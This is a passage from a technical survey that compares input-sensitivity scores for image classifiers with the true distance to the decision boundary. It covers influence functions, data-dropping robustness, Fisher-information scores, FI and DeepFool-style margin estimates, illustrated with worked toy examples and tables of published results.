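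The table shows that protecting an estimator against distant observations conflicts with protecting it against an adversary who can move any observation. An estimator that limits the influence of distant observations must rely more on the central ones, and the adversary will concentrate on those. The median is the extreme case, since it depends only on the middle observation. Lai and Bayraktar look for the best compromise at p = 2 by minimising the adversarial influence function under a cap on gross-error sensitivity. For estimating the centre of normal data, the solution resembles Huber's estimator, in that an observation's influence stops growing beyond a cut-off on each side.

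But the conflict fades as p grows, and it disappears in the last case, where no observation may move by more than η. None of these estimates can then move by more than η either, because each is an average with positive weights that add up to one. A classifier's gradient has no such constraint. The absolute values in the two-pixel gradient add up to 7, and in a real image thousands of small entries can add up to far more. Under the l-infinity limit usual for images, the danger therefore comes from the size of that sum, not from a trade-off with outliers.

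The median's value of 101 also shows that a derivative may hold only for very small changes. Lai and Bayraktar's formula assumes that the observations keep their order, so they let none move more than half the smallest gap between any two. In the middle of 101 standard normal observations, neighbours are only about 0.025 apart. Once the middle observation has passed its neighbour, pushing it further doesn't change the median, and the adversary has to move the neighbour as well. A derivative can therefore overstate how far an adversary can move an estimate, as well as understate it.

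### Which training examples support a prediction

In machine learning, "influence function" usually refers to the effect of a training example, a use that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, introduced to deep learning. The estimate is now the network's trained weights, and the data are the training set. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, give the formula for the influence of training example i on an input x:

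I(i, x) = −g_xᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of the loss (the penalty that training reduces) on example i with respect to the weights, and g_x is the same gradient for the input x. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The product −H⁻¹g_i is Hampel's influence function for the weights. It gives the direction and rate at which they would shift if example i counted for slightly more. Multiplying by g_x turns this shift into a change in the loss on x.

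The label in the loss on x can be the predicted class, so computing training-data influence requires access to the training set but not the true label of x. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the predicted class, so a positive score marks a training example whose removal should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

Training-data influence measures how a prediction on a fixed input changes with the weights, so it does not measure fragility to an adversary, who changes the input and leaves the weights fixed. An image's predicted class may depend on thousands of training examples, none of which matters much alone, even when the image lies right next to the decision boundary.

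Self-influence, the influence of a training example on itself, is useful for cleaning data. In Li and colleagues' version, it equals leverage, a classical measure of how unusual an observation's position is. Ranking training examples by self-influence placed a randomly chosen mislabelled example above a correctly labelled one 97% of the time, and the top fifth of the ranking contained 94.1% of the wrong labels. The influence of one example on another is less dependable in deep networks, because a small change in the training data can make training end at a different minimum of the loss, which Li and colleagues call a global change that local gradients cannot predict.

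Training-data influence can also help to detect tampering. *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) finds the training examples that most support a prediction and checks whether they are also the input's nearest neighbours in the network's internal activations. The two groups largely overlap for normal inputs, but much less for adversarial examples. A detector trained on this difference gave the best results of its time on six attacks and three data sets. However, it looks for signs of a past attack, and an untampered image near the boundary may show none.

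*rSDNet* (Jana and Ghosh, 2026) treats adversarial perturbations as contamination of the training inputs. Its loss gives less weight to examples that fit the model poorly, which makes the trained parameters less sensitive to bad data. The method does not provide a score for a particular input to a trained network.

### Dropping data until the conclusion reverses

Economists ask whether a study's finding that a policy helps would reverse if a few observations were missing. This question is much closer to the one about fragile inputs, because the failure is a change of sign, which is more like a change of class than like an estimate going to infinity. Trying every subset is infeasible. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, calculate that testing every set of 16 households among 16,500, at one second each, would take more than 10⁴⁶ years.

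*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) uses derivatives instead. It gives every observation a weight of 1 and computes how fast the estimate changes with each weight. These influence scores are the values of Hampel's influence function at the observations, divided by the sample size. Dropping an observation takes its weight from 1 to 0, so adding up a group's scores predicts the effect of dropping it. The method sorts the scores and drops the most influential observations until the predicted conclusion reverses.

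Broderick and colleagues' main example is a trial in Mexico that gave some of about 16,500 households access to small loans. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. One household had an influence score of 4.95, so the estimate without it should be about 0.40. They reran the regression without it and got 0.4. Removing 15 households turned the result into a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars.

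They also examined a study of Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and predicted which observations they would need to drop to change 42 conclusions about health. When they refitted without those observations, 40 of the conclusions changed as predicted, and most of the changes required dropping less than 1% of the sample.

Their criterion has the same form as a logit margin divided by a slope. Let Δ be the change in the estimate that would reverse the conclusion, and let σ be the root-mean-square value of the influence function over the sample. The method predicts a reversal when Δ/σ is below a threshold that depends mostly on the fraction of data dropped. For 1% of the data and normally distributed scores, the threshold is 0.0266. In a sample of 10,000, the standard error is σ/100, so an effect of 2.5 standard errors equals 0.025σ. That effect is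 statistically significant, but dropping 1% of the data can reverse it. A larger sample shrinks the standard error but does not change the threshold.

A single refit can check a predicted reversal, but it can't check a prediction that no small group can reverse the result. The 40 successes out of 42 are therefore good evidence that the method is right when it predicts a reversal, but little evidence that it is right when it predicts none. Attacks on a classifier have the same asymmetry, since a successful attack shows that an input is fragile but a failed one does not show that it is robust.

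### Reversals that influence scores miss

Huang and colleagues looked for cases where the method misses a fragile result. They generated 1,000 points around a line with slope −1 and added one point at (1,000,000, 1,000,000). The fitted slope was nearly 1, and dropping the extra point brought it back to nearly −1. But the extra point's influence score was close to zero, and the method incorrectly predicted that dropping any single point would leave the sign unchanged.

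A short calculation shows why. If one ignores the intercept and gives the extra point a weight of w, the fitted slope is approximately

(−1,000 + 10¹²w) / (1,000 + 10¹²w)

At w = 1 the derivative is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the predicted effect of dropping the point is about two billionths, while the true effect is 2. The slope stays near 1 until w is almost zero, and it changes sign only at w = 10⁻⁹. The point has pulled the line so close to itself that slightly reducing its weight makes almost no difference.

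Measuring the exact effect of dropping each point solves this case, but it can miss the joint effect of a group of points. Huang and colleagues placed ten points far from 1,000 others. The fitted slope was 0.52 with all the data and −0.99 without the ten. A rough calculation from their settings suggests that dropping just one of the ten lowers the slope by about 0.007, because the other nine keep the line almost where it was. Ten such effects add up to about 0.07, but dropping all ten together lowers the slope by 1.51. Statisticians call this masking. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) likewise note in their survey of machine-learning methods, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, that a group of related training examples can have a much larger effect than the sum of their individual effects.

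The problem also occurs in real data. In a gene-expression study of 65,539 cells, dropping 172 cells changes a slope from 0.536 to −0.003. In a sample of 340 house sales, dropping three houses with pools changes the estimated effect of pool area on price from 207.78 to −6.66. Methods that add up individual effects, whether approximate or exact, missed both sign changes even when allowed to drop up to 1% of the data.

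One simple procedure passed every test. It computes the exact effect of dropping each observation, drops the most influential one, refits the model and repeats. Because it measures again after every step, it has the same advantage that a 20-step attack has over a single gradient step. It is also slower. On a simulated data set of 75,000 observations, it took 75 seconds, while adding up influence scores took 0.03 seconds. It can fail on contrived data sets, but Huang and colleagues found no realistic ones where it did. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes a newer search for influential groups that can handle millions of observations.

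A reversal does not always indicate a problem with the data, either. An effect near zero changes sign easily, much as a prediction with a small logit margin changes class easily. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) argues that rules based on a change of sign can flag stable effects and miss harmful influence, and proposes testing whether the largest influence exceeds what ordinary sampling variation would produce.

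All of these failures arose without an adversary. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) adds one who alters training labels just enough to change the decision each label implies. An altered point's influence grows with the size of the alteration, so the smallest alteration that changes the decision also produces the weakest first-order signal.

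## Scores computed from derivatives at the input

One can calculate the initial slope of an image's margin-loss curve without attacking the image. Most local sensitivity scores (label-free scores computed from derivatives at the input) are variants of this slope. They differ in which output they track and how they measure perturbation size, and some of these choices remove the connection with the input margin.

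### The gradient norm and the Jacobian norm

The simplest score is the length of v, the gradient of the logit gap. This length is the initial slope of the margin-loss curve under an l2 limit. It takes one backward pass to compute, but it leaves out the size of the gap.

The Jacobian is a table of derivatives with one row per logit and one column per number in the image, so it is 10 by 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Computing it takes one backward pass per class. Its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Adding random noise with a small standard deviation σ to every pixel value moves the logits by a root-mean-square distance of σ times this norm. Its spectral norm is the furthest that an l2 change of length 1 can move the logits, so it measures the effect of an adversarial change instead of random noise.

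Both norms include changes in the logits that don't affect the prediction. In the two-pixel classifier, the rows of the Jacobian are (4, 1) and (1, 5), and the Frobenius norm is 6.6. Adding 10x₁ to both logits raises the norm to 18.5, but leaves the logit gap, the softmax probabilities and the input margin unchanged for every image. The gradient of the logit gap also stays the same, because the added terms cancel.

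"Jacobian norm" can also mean the gradient length of a single output. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, use it for the log-loss, which is −log p for a class with probability p. With two classes, the choice of output has a simple effect, where p is now the probability of the predicted class:

| Output | Length of its gradient |
|---|---|
| Logit gap | ‖v‖ |
| Log-loss of the predicted class | (1 − p)‖v‖ |
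| Probability of the predicted class | p(1 − p)‖v‖ |

When the classifier is 99.9% confident, the gradient of the log-loss is a thousandth as long as the gradient of the logit gap.

### The input Fisher matrix

Another approach is to measure how much the whole list of predicted probabilities changes. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For probabilities p_i at x and q_i at x + δ, it is

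KL = Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i) = −Σ p_i [log q_i − log p_i]

It is zero if the two lists are equal and positive otherwise. For small δ, we can replace each bracket with g_i·δ + ½δᵀH_iδ, where g_i and H_i are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of log p_i with respect to the input.

The first-order part disappears. Since p_i g_i is the gradient of p_i, the sum of these terms is the gradient of Σ p_i, which is always 1. For the second-order part, differentiating log p_i twice gives H_i = ∇²p_i/p_i − g_i g_iᵀ. When we multiply by p_i and add up, the terms ∇²p_i cancel for the same reason, and what remains is

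KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = Σ p_i g_i g_iᵀ

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses λ, the largest eigenvalue of the input Fisher matrix F, as a score. Among all input changes of l2 length r, the one along the corresponding eigenvector changes the probabilities most, producing a KL divergence of about λr²/2. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same eigenvector to build attacks for training. It limits the change to any single pixel value, so the attacks shift every pixel value by the full amount allowed and take only the signs from the eigenvector.

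For a CIFAR-10 image, F has 3,072² entries, about 9.4 million. For the chest X-rays of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, it would have about 1.1 trillion. Fortunately, one never has to write it down. Let G be the matrix whose columns are √p_i g_i, so that F = GGᵀ. The matrix M = GᵀG has only one row and one column per class. If Mu = λu, then

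F(Gu) = G(GᵀG)u = λ(Gu)

so every nonzero eigenvalue of M is also an eigenvalue of F, and vice versa. Finding λ for a CIFAR-10 image therefore requires a 10-by-10 matrix, and for the X-rays, which have two classes, a 2-by-2 matrix.

Computing the gradients is the slowest step, because each class needs its own backward pass. Zhang and colleagues compared the running time of the score with that of 20-step PGD, the attack of Mądry and colleagues, on 500 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The score took 3.2 times as long as the attack on one network and 1.3 times as long on another. A score slower than the attack has little value for screening, so the method suits problems with few classes.

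Someone who can see only a classifier's outputs can estimate λ by trying random directions, but these mostly miss the sensitive one. On a set of chest X-rays, Zhang and colleagues estimated λ as 0.0056 with random directions and 5.95 with gradients.

### Why confident predictions score near zero

With two classes, the gradient of log p is (1 − p)v for the predicted class and −pv for the other. Substituting these into the definition of F gives

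F = [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] vvᵀ = p(1 − p) vvᵀ, so λ = p(1 − p)‖v‖²

The only sensitive direction is therefore the gradient of the logit gap, which can be computed with one backward pass. Compared with the gradient length, λ adds only the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident, an effect known as softmax saturation.

The table shows the effect of scaling the weights of the two-pixel classifier. Scaling does not move the boundary, so the l2 input margin of the example image is 0.04 in every row. The last two columns compare the KL that F predicts at the boundary with the true value.

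| Weights multiplied by | Top probability | Gradient length | λ | Predicted KL | True KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 5 | 6.2 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 88% | 50 | 262 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 99.75% | 150 | 55 | 0.044 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 99.9999998% | 500 | 0.0005 | 0.0000004 | 0.69 |

The score rises by a factor of 42 and then falls by a factor of about 500,000, while the adversary's task stays the same. In the last row, the classifier is so confident that a tiny change to the input hardly affects the probabilities, but they shift completely within a distance of 0.04.

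Saturation can also make λ rank two images in the wrong order under the same classifier. For a confident prediction, p(1 − p) is about e^(−m), where m is the logit margin. Suppose one image has a logit margin of 12 and a gradient length of 100, and another has a logit margin of 1 and a gradient length of 1. If the slopes stay constant up to the boundary, the first image is 0.12 from the boundary and the second is 1 from it, about eight times as far. But λ is 0.06 for the first image and 0.20 for the second.

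More classes do not remove the effect. Zhang and colleagues prove that λ is at most 2 max p_k(1 − p_k) times the squared spectral norm of the Jacobian, and every p_k(1 − p_k) is close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability. (The bound in their main text leaves out the 2, and some two-class classifiers violate that version.)

They consider this weighting an advantage over a plain gradient, and take a low value at a confident prediction as a sign that the region is stable. This interpretation is correct for infinitesimal changes. To check larger ones, they measured the error of the KL approximation for perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The error was at most 0.0017 for any of four networks, which they judge negligible. But they compared it with λ instead of the KL, so the check doesn't show whether the error is small relative to the KL. In the last row of the table above,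 the approximation is too small by a factor of more than a million.

The matrix also gives δ and −δ the same score, δᵀFδ, so a change that strengthens the prediction counts as much as one that weakens it. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information* therefore warns that for changes of finite size, a larger λ does not necessarily mean a larger loss of confidence or accuracy.

### From Cook's local influence to FI

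Shu and Zhu's own score comes from "local influence", a statistical method R. Dennis Cook proposed in 1986. Cook wanted to study how a fitted model responds to slight changes in its data or assumptions, as an alternative to dropping whole observations. Cook's measure is a curvature, so it needs second derivatives. Shu and Zhu left it out of their experiments because the matrix of second derivatives was too large to compute.

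Their main objection to Cook's measure and the Jacobian norm is that both depend on the units of the perturbation. If we store pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, every gradient becomes 255 times smaller. This is harmless when we compare images under one classifier, but it is a problem when we compare changes to pixels with changes to weights, or changes to the weights of two different kinds of layer, because these have no natural common unit.

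Shu and Zhu therefore measure the size of a perturbation by how much it changes the predicted probabilities. Their score is called FI, for first-order influence. For an objective f, such as the log-loss of the predicted class, it is

FI = the largest (∇f·δ)² / (δᵀFδ) over all directions δ = ∇fᵀF⁺∇f

Here F⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of F, which inverts F in the directions where F is not zero. If new units make all the pixel values k times larger, the squared gradient of f and the matrix F both shrink by a factor of k², so the ratio stays the same. Shu and Zhu prove that FI is also unchanged by any other smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

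### What the invariance costs

When the perturbation may change every pixel, FI depends only on the classifier's confidence. Shu and Zhu do not state this result, but it follows from their formula in a few steps.

Let c be the predicted class, p its probability and f = −log p. A small change δ alters the log-probability of each class i by a_i. The numerator of FI is then a_c² and the denominator is Σ p_i a_i². Because the probabilities must still add to one, Σ p_i a_i = 0.

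Suppose that the Jacobian of the log-probabilities has full rank, which is the number of classes minus one. Then some δ produces any set of a_i that satisfies this condition. With thousands of pixels and ten classes, this is the normal case. To make the ratio as large as possible, we fix a_c = a and make the denominator as small as possible. The other classes have a total probability of 1 − p, and their terms p_i a_i must add up to −pa. The sum of squares is smallest when all their a_i are equal, so each is −pa/(1 − p). The denominator becomes

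pa² + (1 − p) · p²a²/(1 − p)² = pa²/(1 − p)

and dividing a² by this gives

FI = (1 − p)/p

Because the gradients cancel, this score requires only p, which comes from one run through the network. It ranks images in exactly the same order as the top softmax probability, from least to most confident. For the two-pixel image, FI equals e^(−m), which is 0.82 with the original weights and 0.000000002 with weights a hundred times larger, although the input margin is the same.

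More generally, no score with this invariance can measure a distance. If we stretch the space of images by a factor of 1,000, every input margin becomes 1,000 times longer, but the score does not change. Making weights and pixels comparable in this way therefore discards the input margin, which is the quantity that defines a fragile input.

We can use the formula to convert Shu and Zhu's results into probabilities. They calculated FI for a ResNet50 network on CIFAR-10, using the predicted class and all pixels.

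| Percentile | FI, training images | Top probability | FI, test images | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75th | 0.003 | 99.7% | 0.031 | 97.0% |
| 90th | 0.023 | 97.8% | 0.343 | 74.5% |
| 95th | 0.064 | 94.0% | 0.678 | 59.6% |
| 99th | 0.316 | 76.0% | 1.215 | 45.1% |
| Highest | 2.160 | 31.6% | 3.579 | 21.8% |

With ten classes, the top probability is at least 10%, so FI can't exceed 9, and none of the reported values does. Shu and Zhu interpret the larger values on test images as greater sensitivity. In terms of confidence, they mean that the network is less sure about test images than about training images, as expected from its accuracy of 88.70% on the former and 99.78% on the latter.

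Two of their other observations fit the derivation. The pattern of FI values was very similar when they perturbed all the weights instead of the pixels, and it was stable across layers when they perturbed one layer at a time. The derivation is not specific to pixels, so any perturbation with enough independent directions should give (1 − p)/p.

They also used FI to find outliers among training images, this time with the log-loss of the true class. Since p is then e^(−loss), FI equals e^loss − 1 and ranks images in the same order as ordinary training loss. In a test on handwritten digits with added outliers, each made by overlapping two digits, FI found the outliers with fewer false alarms than the Jacobian norm, but the training loss should have done equally well.

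### Single pixels and patches

Shu and Zhu also compute FI for one pixel at a time, to map where an image is vulnerable. A single pixel can be changed in fewer directions than the whole image, so its FI can range from zero to (1 − p)/p. It is near the maximum if changing the pixel moves probability between the predicted class and all the others in proportion to their probabilities, and near zero if the change only moves probability between two of the other classes. A pixel map can therefore contain information that the confidence does not.

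FI still doesn't include a distance. If a pixel's effect on every log-probability becomes a thousand times weaker, its FI stays the same, so a pixel with almost no effect can score as high as one with a large effect.

How much a map can vary also depends on the number of classes. With two classes, a single pixel value gives full rank, so every pixel that has any effect gets the same score. With ten classes, a patch of 3 by 3 pixels has enough values for full rank. Shu and Zhu drew maps with patches 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and found that the vulnerable areas grew with patch size, as one would expect if more patches were reaching the maximum score.

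*Breach in the Shield* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies FI to models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. In one example, the model assigned a probability of 72% to the correct answer, a bat star. The pixel scores were between 0 and 1 in the background and reached 4.9 around the relevant animals and plants. These values are hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives a maximum score of 0.39 at that probability. With four possible answers and three colour values per pixel, nearly every pixel should score exactly that maximum. Rounding errors in inverting a nearly singular matrix might explain the difference, or the reported scores may be rescaled.

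Even so, the scores located important parts of images. When Dai and colleagues masked the ten patches with the highest scores in the bat star example, the probability of the correct answer fell to 43% and the model chose a different answer. They repeated the masking on a benchmark and compared FI with the Jacobian norm and with a saliency map, another gradient-based method. Masking the patches chosen by FI reduced accuracy the most in four of five categories. For questions about actions, accuracy fell from 81% to 32% with FI and to 66% with the Jacobian norm. The formula alone predicts almost no variation between pixels, so these results support the scores as Dai and colleagues computed them more than the theory behind them.

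A low score did not guarantee safety. In one example, telling the model to ignore noise and possible masks lowered the pixel scores, but masking two patches still led to a wrong answer.

On text, the advantage was small. Dai and colleagues attacked the most sensitive 0.1% of the numbers that represent the first word or word fragment of a question. FI gave the lowest accuracy in 13 of 16 comparisons, but for the two largest models it beat the next best method by at most 1.1 percentage points. Those models scored between 19.5% and 28.4% after every attack, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which left little room for the methods to differ.

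*Input-Dependent Fisher Information* also examines parts of images. It projects a medical image onto the leading eigenvectors of F and calls the result the sensitive component. Replacing the 1–3% of pixels that were strongest in this component with noise hurt classification much more than replacing the weakest pixels of the remainder. This contrast was larger than for six established methods of highlighting important pixels, on retinal scans, chest X-rays and simulated brain scans. The sensitive component shows where an image is sensitive but not which of a hospital's images are fragile, and the study does not rank images against one another.

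### Comparing networks by their average score

Zhang and colleagues average λ over 500 images to compare networks and data sets. In an encouraging basic check, adversarial training of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 reduced the average from 2.38 to 0.82, and the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which searches for a small l2 change, fell from 94% to 30%. But PGD at 8/255 still succeeded on 87% of images.

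The table shows their comparison of four adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, followed by ResNet18 on three other data sets. The medical images are chest X-rays.

| Network and data | Mean λ | Mean 1/λ | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | 2.18 | 5.2 | 55% | 95% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 125 | 23% | 89% |
| ViT-B-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 77 | 39% | 97% |
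| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 14% | 56% |
| ResNet18, medical | 5.95 | 36 | 37% | 99% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.11 | 1.4 | 95% | 100% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 5.7 | 62% | 95% |

VGG16 is the most robust network both by mean λ and under both attacks. But ResNet18 is more sensitive than the transformer ViT-B-16 by mean λ, although both attacks succeeded more often on ViT-B-16. The medical images are also five times as sensitive as ImageNet by mean λ, although CW succeeded on 37% of the medical images and 95% of the ImageNet images.

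The mean of 1/λ, which Zhang and colleagues also propose, puts both groups in the same order as CW. This is weak evidence because it comes from only four networks and three data sets. A few very sensitive images can dominate the mean of λ, since a mean has a breakdown point of zero, whereas the mean of 1/λ depends mostly on the images with the smallest λ, which tend to be those with the most confident predictions.

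The means of λ and 1/λ together also show that scores vary widely between images under the same network. If every medical image had a λ of 5.95, the mean of 1/λ would be 0.17. It is 36, so at least one image must have a λ below 0.03. A fragility warning would have to rely on these differences between images, and comparing averages does not test whether they correspond to differences in input margin.

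Zhang and colleagues compared scores image by image in one test and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between a robustness measure based on λ and one based on the gradient norm. But both measures come from the same gradients at the same point, so they could agree perfectly and both be wrong about what happens at 8/255.

### Ranking inputs and attacking them

In *mFI-PSO*, Shu, Shi and colleagues (2020) sorted whole images by FI and then attacked them on an ordinary ResNet32. They selected correctly classified images with an FI of at least 0.2, 0.1 or 0.01 and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.15, almost five times the usual 8/255. Their attacks included PGD and their own method, which uses a particle swarm, a search that needs no gradients.

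Each of their groups contains the previous one, so subtracting each group from the next gives separate bands of CIFAR-10 test images. The formula for FI gives the corresponding probabilities.

| FI | Top probability | Images | PGD success | Particle swarm success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or more | up to 83% | 229 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 83–91% | 156 | 99% | 87% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 91–99% | 623 | 49% | 91% |

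PGD failed on half of the images in the lowest FI band, but the particle swarm succeeded on 91% of the same band under the same limit. Most of the images that PGD failed to change were therefore fragile too. The fall in PGD's success rate is largely due to PGD's limitations as an attack, and it makes FI look like a better fragility score than it is.

Because some of the attacks were slow, Shu and colleagues did not attack the other 8,120 correctly classified test images, which have an FI below 0.01 and a top probability above 99%. Tao and colleagues' ordinary network classified no CIFAR-10 image correctly under attack at 8/255, about a fifth of the radius used here. If Shu and colleagues' network is similar, nearly all of those 8,120 images are also fragile, even though their FI scores are the lowest.

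## Estimating the distance to the decision boundary from margin and slope

The gradient of the logit margin measures how fast an adversary can shrink the margin. To turn that rate into a distance, we also need the size of the margin. At a slope of 4, an adversary must move the input a distance of 0.5 to close a margin of 2, but only 0.1 to close a margin of 0.4.

### Dividing the margin by the slope

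The tangent to the margin-loss curve is r‖v‖\*, where ‖v‖\* is the dual norm of the gradient of the logit gap. The radius at which it reaches the logit margin m is the first-order estimate of the input margin:

d(x) ≈ m / ‖v‖\*

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives the l2 version from the formula for the distance between a point and a plane. The estimate is exact if the gap is linear all the way to the boundary, as it is in the original two-pixel classifier.

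With more than two classes, the runner-up may not have the nearest boundary. Suppose the second class trails by 2 with a slope of 4, and the third trails by 3 with a slope of 15. The boundary with the second class is 0.5 away, but the boundary with the third is only 0.2 away. One therefore computes the ratio for every class j other than the predicted class i and takes the smallest:

d(x) ≈ the smallest (z_i − z_j) / ‖∇z_i − ∇z_j‖\* over all j

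This takes one backward pass per class.

Unlike λ and FI, the ratio scales as a distance should. It stays the same when all the weights grow by the same factor, and it grows in proportion when the space of images is stretched.

A similar ratio gives a guarantee instead of an estimate. If L is the steepest slope within some radius of the input, the lead can't fall faster than L per unit of distance there, so no change within that radius and shorter than m/L can alter the class. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind. The first-order estimate uses the slope at the input instead of L, which is much harder to find. Ngnawé and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient algorithm can compute L exactly.

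The estimate also takes little enough computation to use in training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) tests a loss that penalises training images whose estimated margin is too small, so training doesn't require a search for adversarial examples in every batch.

### DeepFool and later searches for the boundary

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned the estimate into an attack by repeating it. The attack treats the classifier as linear around the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that linear classifier, and repeats with new gradients until the class changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. With two classes, the iteration is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. DeepFool usually took fewer than three rounds.

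DeepFool repeats the first-order step until it crosses the boundary, which corrects the estimate for only one of the curved versions of the two-pixel classifier. When the extra term is subtracted from the dog logit, the first-order estimate is 0.029 and the true input margin is 0.053. DeepFool's successive points lie at distances of 0.029, 0.046, 0.052 and 0.053, so it reaches the true margin. When the term is added, the true margin is 0.022. DeepFool's first step of 0.029 already crosses the boundary, so it stops there and overestimates the distance.

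DeepFool returns a change that does alter the class, so it can overestimate the input margin but, unlike the one-step estimate, can't underestimate it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest such change. On two CIFAR-10 networks, its changes were four to five times smaller than those of a one-step gradient attack. They were also slightly smaller than those of Szegedy and colleagues' search, which took more than 30 times as long.

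DeepFool always steps toward the boundary from its current point, so it can end up further from the original image than necessary. The FAB attack, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), addresses this by projecting both the current point and the original image onto the approximate boundary and moving to a point between the two projections. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combined several attacks that look for the smallest change. Each attack gives an upper bound on the input margin, so the smallest change found gives the tightest bound.

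Computing the gradient once and walking along it until the class changes takes less computation. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, tried this on a small network that distinguished ships from planes. The boundary along this line was on average 1.06 times as far away as the nearest boundary point they could find, although 7% of the walks left the range of valid images before the class changed. The one-step ratio was much less accurate on the same network, with some errors of a factor of 20 or more.

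### Two inputs ranked by seven scores

In this example, a two-class classifier has a logit gap that is linear from each of two inputs, A and B, to the decision boundary. A has a logit margin of 2 and a slope of 4, so its l2 input margin is exactly 0.5. B has a logit margin of 8 and a slope of 40, so its input margin is 0.2. B is therefore more fragile. The table shows the scores from the previous section for both inputs.

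| Score | Input A | Input B | More fragile according to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2 | 8 | A |
| Top probability | 88% | 99.97% | A |
| FI | 0.135 | 0.0003 | A |
| Gradient length of the log-loss | 0.48 | 0.013 | A |
| Largest eigenvalue λ of the input Fisher matrix | 1.68 | 0.54 | A |
| Gradient length of the logit gap | 4 | 40 | B |
| Margin divided by slope | 0.5 | 0.2 | B |

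Five of the seven scores point to the wrong input. The logit margin, the top probability and FI leave out the slope. λ includes the slope, but softmax saturation outweighs it. From A to B, the squared slope grows by a factor of 100, while p(1 − p) shrinks by a factor of 313.

Choosing by the gradient length of the logit gap gives the right input only because the margins happen to be favourable. A third input with the same gradient length as B, 40, but a margin of 40 would be 1.0 from the boundary, five times as far as B.

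With two classes, λ and p together contain enough information to recover the distance. The margin is log(p/(1 − p)) and the slope is √(λ/(p(1 − p))), so

d = log(p/(1 − p)) · √(p(1 − p)/λ)

For B this gives 8 × 0.025 = 0.2. Someone who has already computed λ can therefore get a much better fragility score by combining it with the confidence.

The same ratio predicts the effect of random noise. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) estimates the share of noisy copies of an input that keep its class. For two classes and normal noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, the estimate is Φ(d/σ), where d is the first-order distance. If σ is 0.2, about 99% of A's noisy copies and 84% of B's keep their class. In a CIFAR-10 image, noise of this strength has a typical length of 11, 55 times B's input margin, but almost none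 of it points towards the boundary. For 50 images, the formula took 2 seconds on a graphics processor, while classifying 10,000 noisy copies of each took about 20 minutes.

### Margin consistency

The logit margin ranks A and B in the wrong order because B's logit margin is four times A's but its slope is ten times A's. It would have ranked them correctly if B's slope had been less than four times A's. Whether a classifier's logit margin can replace its input margin therefore depends on how much the slope varies between inputs.

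Ngnawé and colleagues call a classifier margin-consistent if the two margins put every pair of inputs in the same order:

d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) if and only if m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂), for all x₁ and x₂

They prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for the logit margin to detect fragile inputs perfectly. If a classifier is margin-consistent, then for any finite set of inputs and any radius ε, there is a threshold t such that the inputs with logit margin m ≤ t are exactly the fragile ones. Conversely, if such a threshold exists for every finite set and every radius, the classifier is margin-consistent.

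To prove the first part, take the fragile input with the largest input margin, x₀, and set t = m(x₀). An input is fragile exactly when its input margin is at most d(x₀). By margin consistency, that happens exactly when its logit margin is at most t. (If no input is fragile, t = 0 works.)

For the second part, suppose the classifier is not margin-consistent. Then some pair is in the wrong order, like A and B. At a radius of 0.2, B is fragile and A is not. A threshold that flags B must be at least 8, but then it also flags A, whose margin is 2, so no threshold separates them.

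A misordered pair causes an error only when the radius falls between its two input margins. At a radius of 0.1 neither A nor B is fragile, and at 0.6 both are, so a perfect threshold exists in either case. An operator who cares about a single radius can therefore tolerate many misordered pairs, provided that both margins in each pair lie on the same side of that radius.

The proof uses no special property of logits, so it would work for any score. The theorem establishes what a perfect score must do, but finding out how close real classifiers come to this requires measurement.

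### Why the slope might be nearly constant

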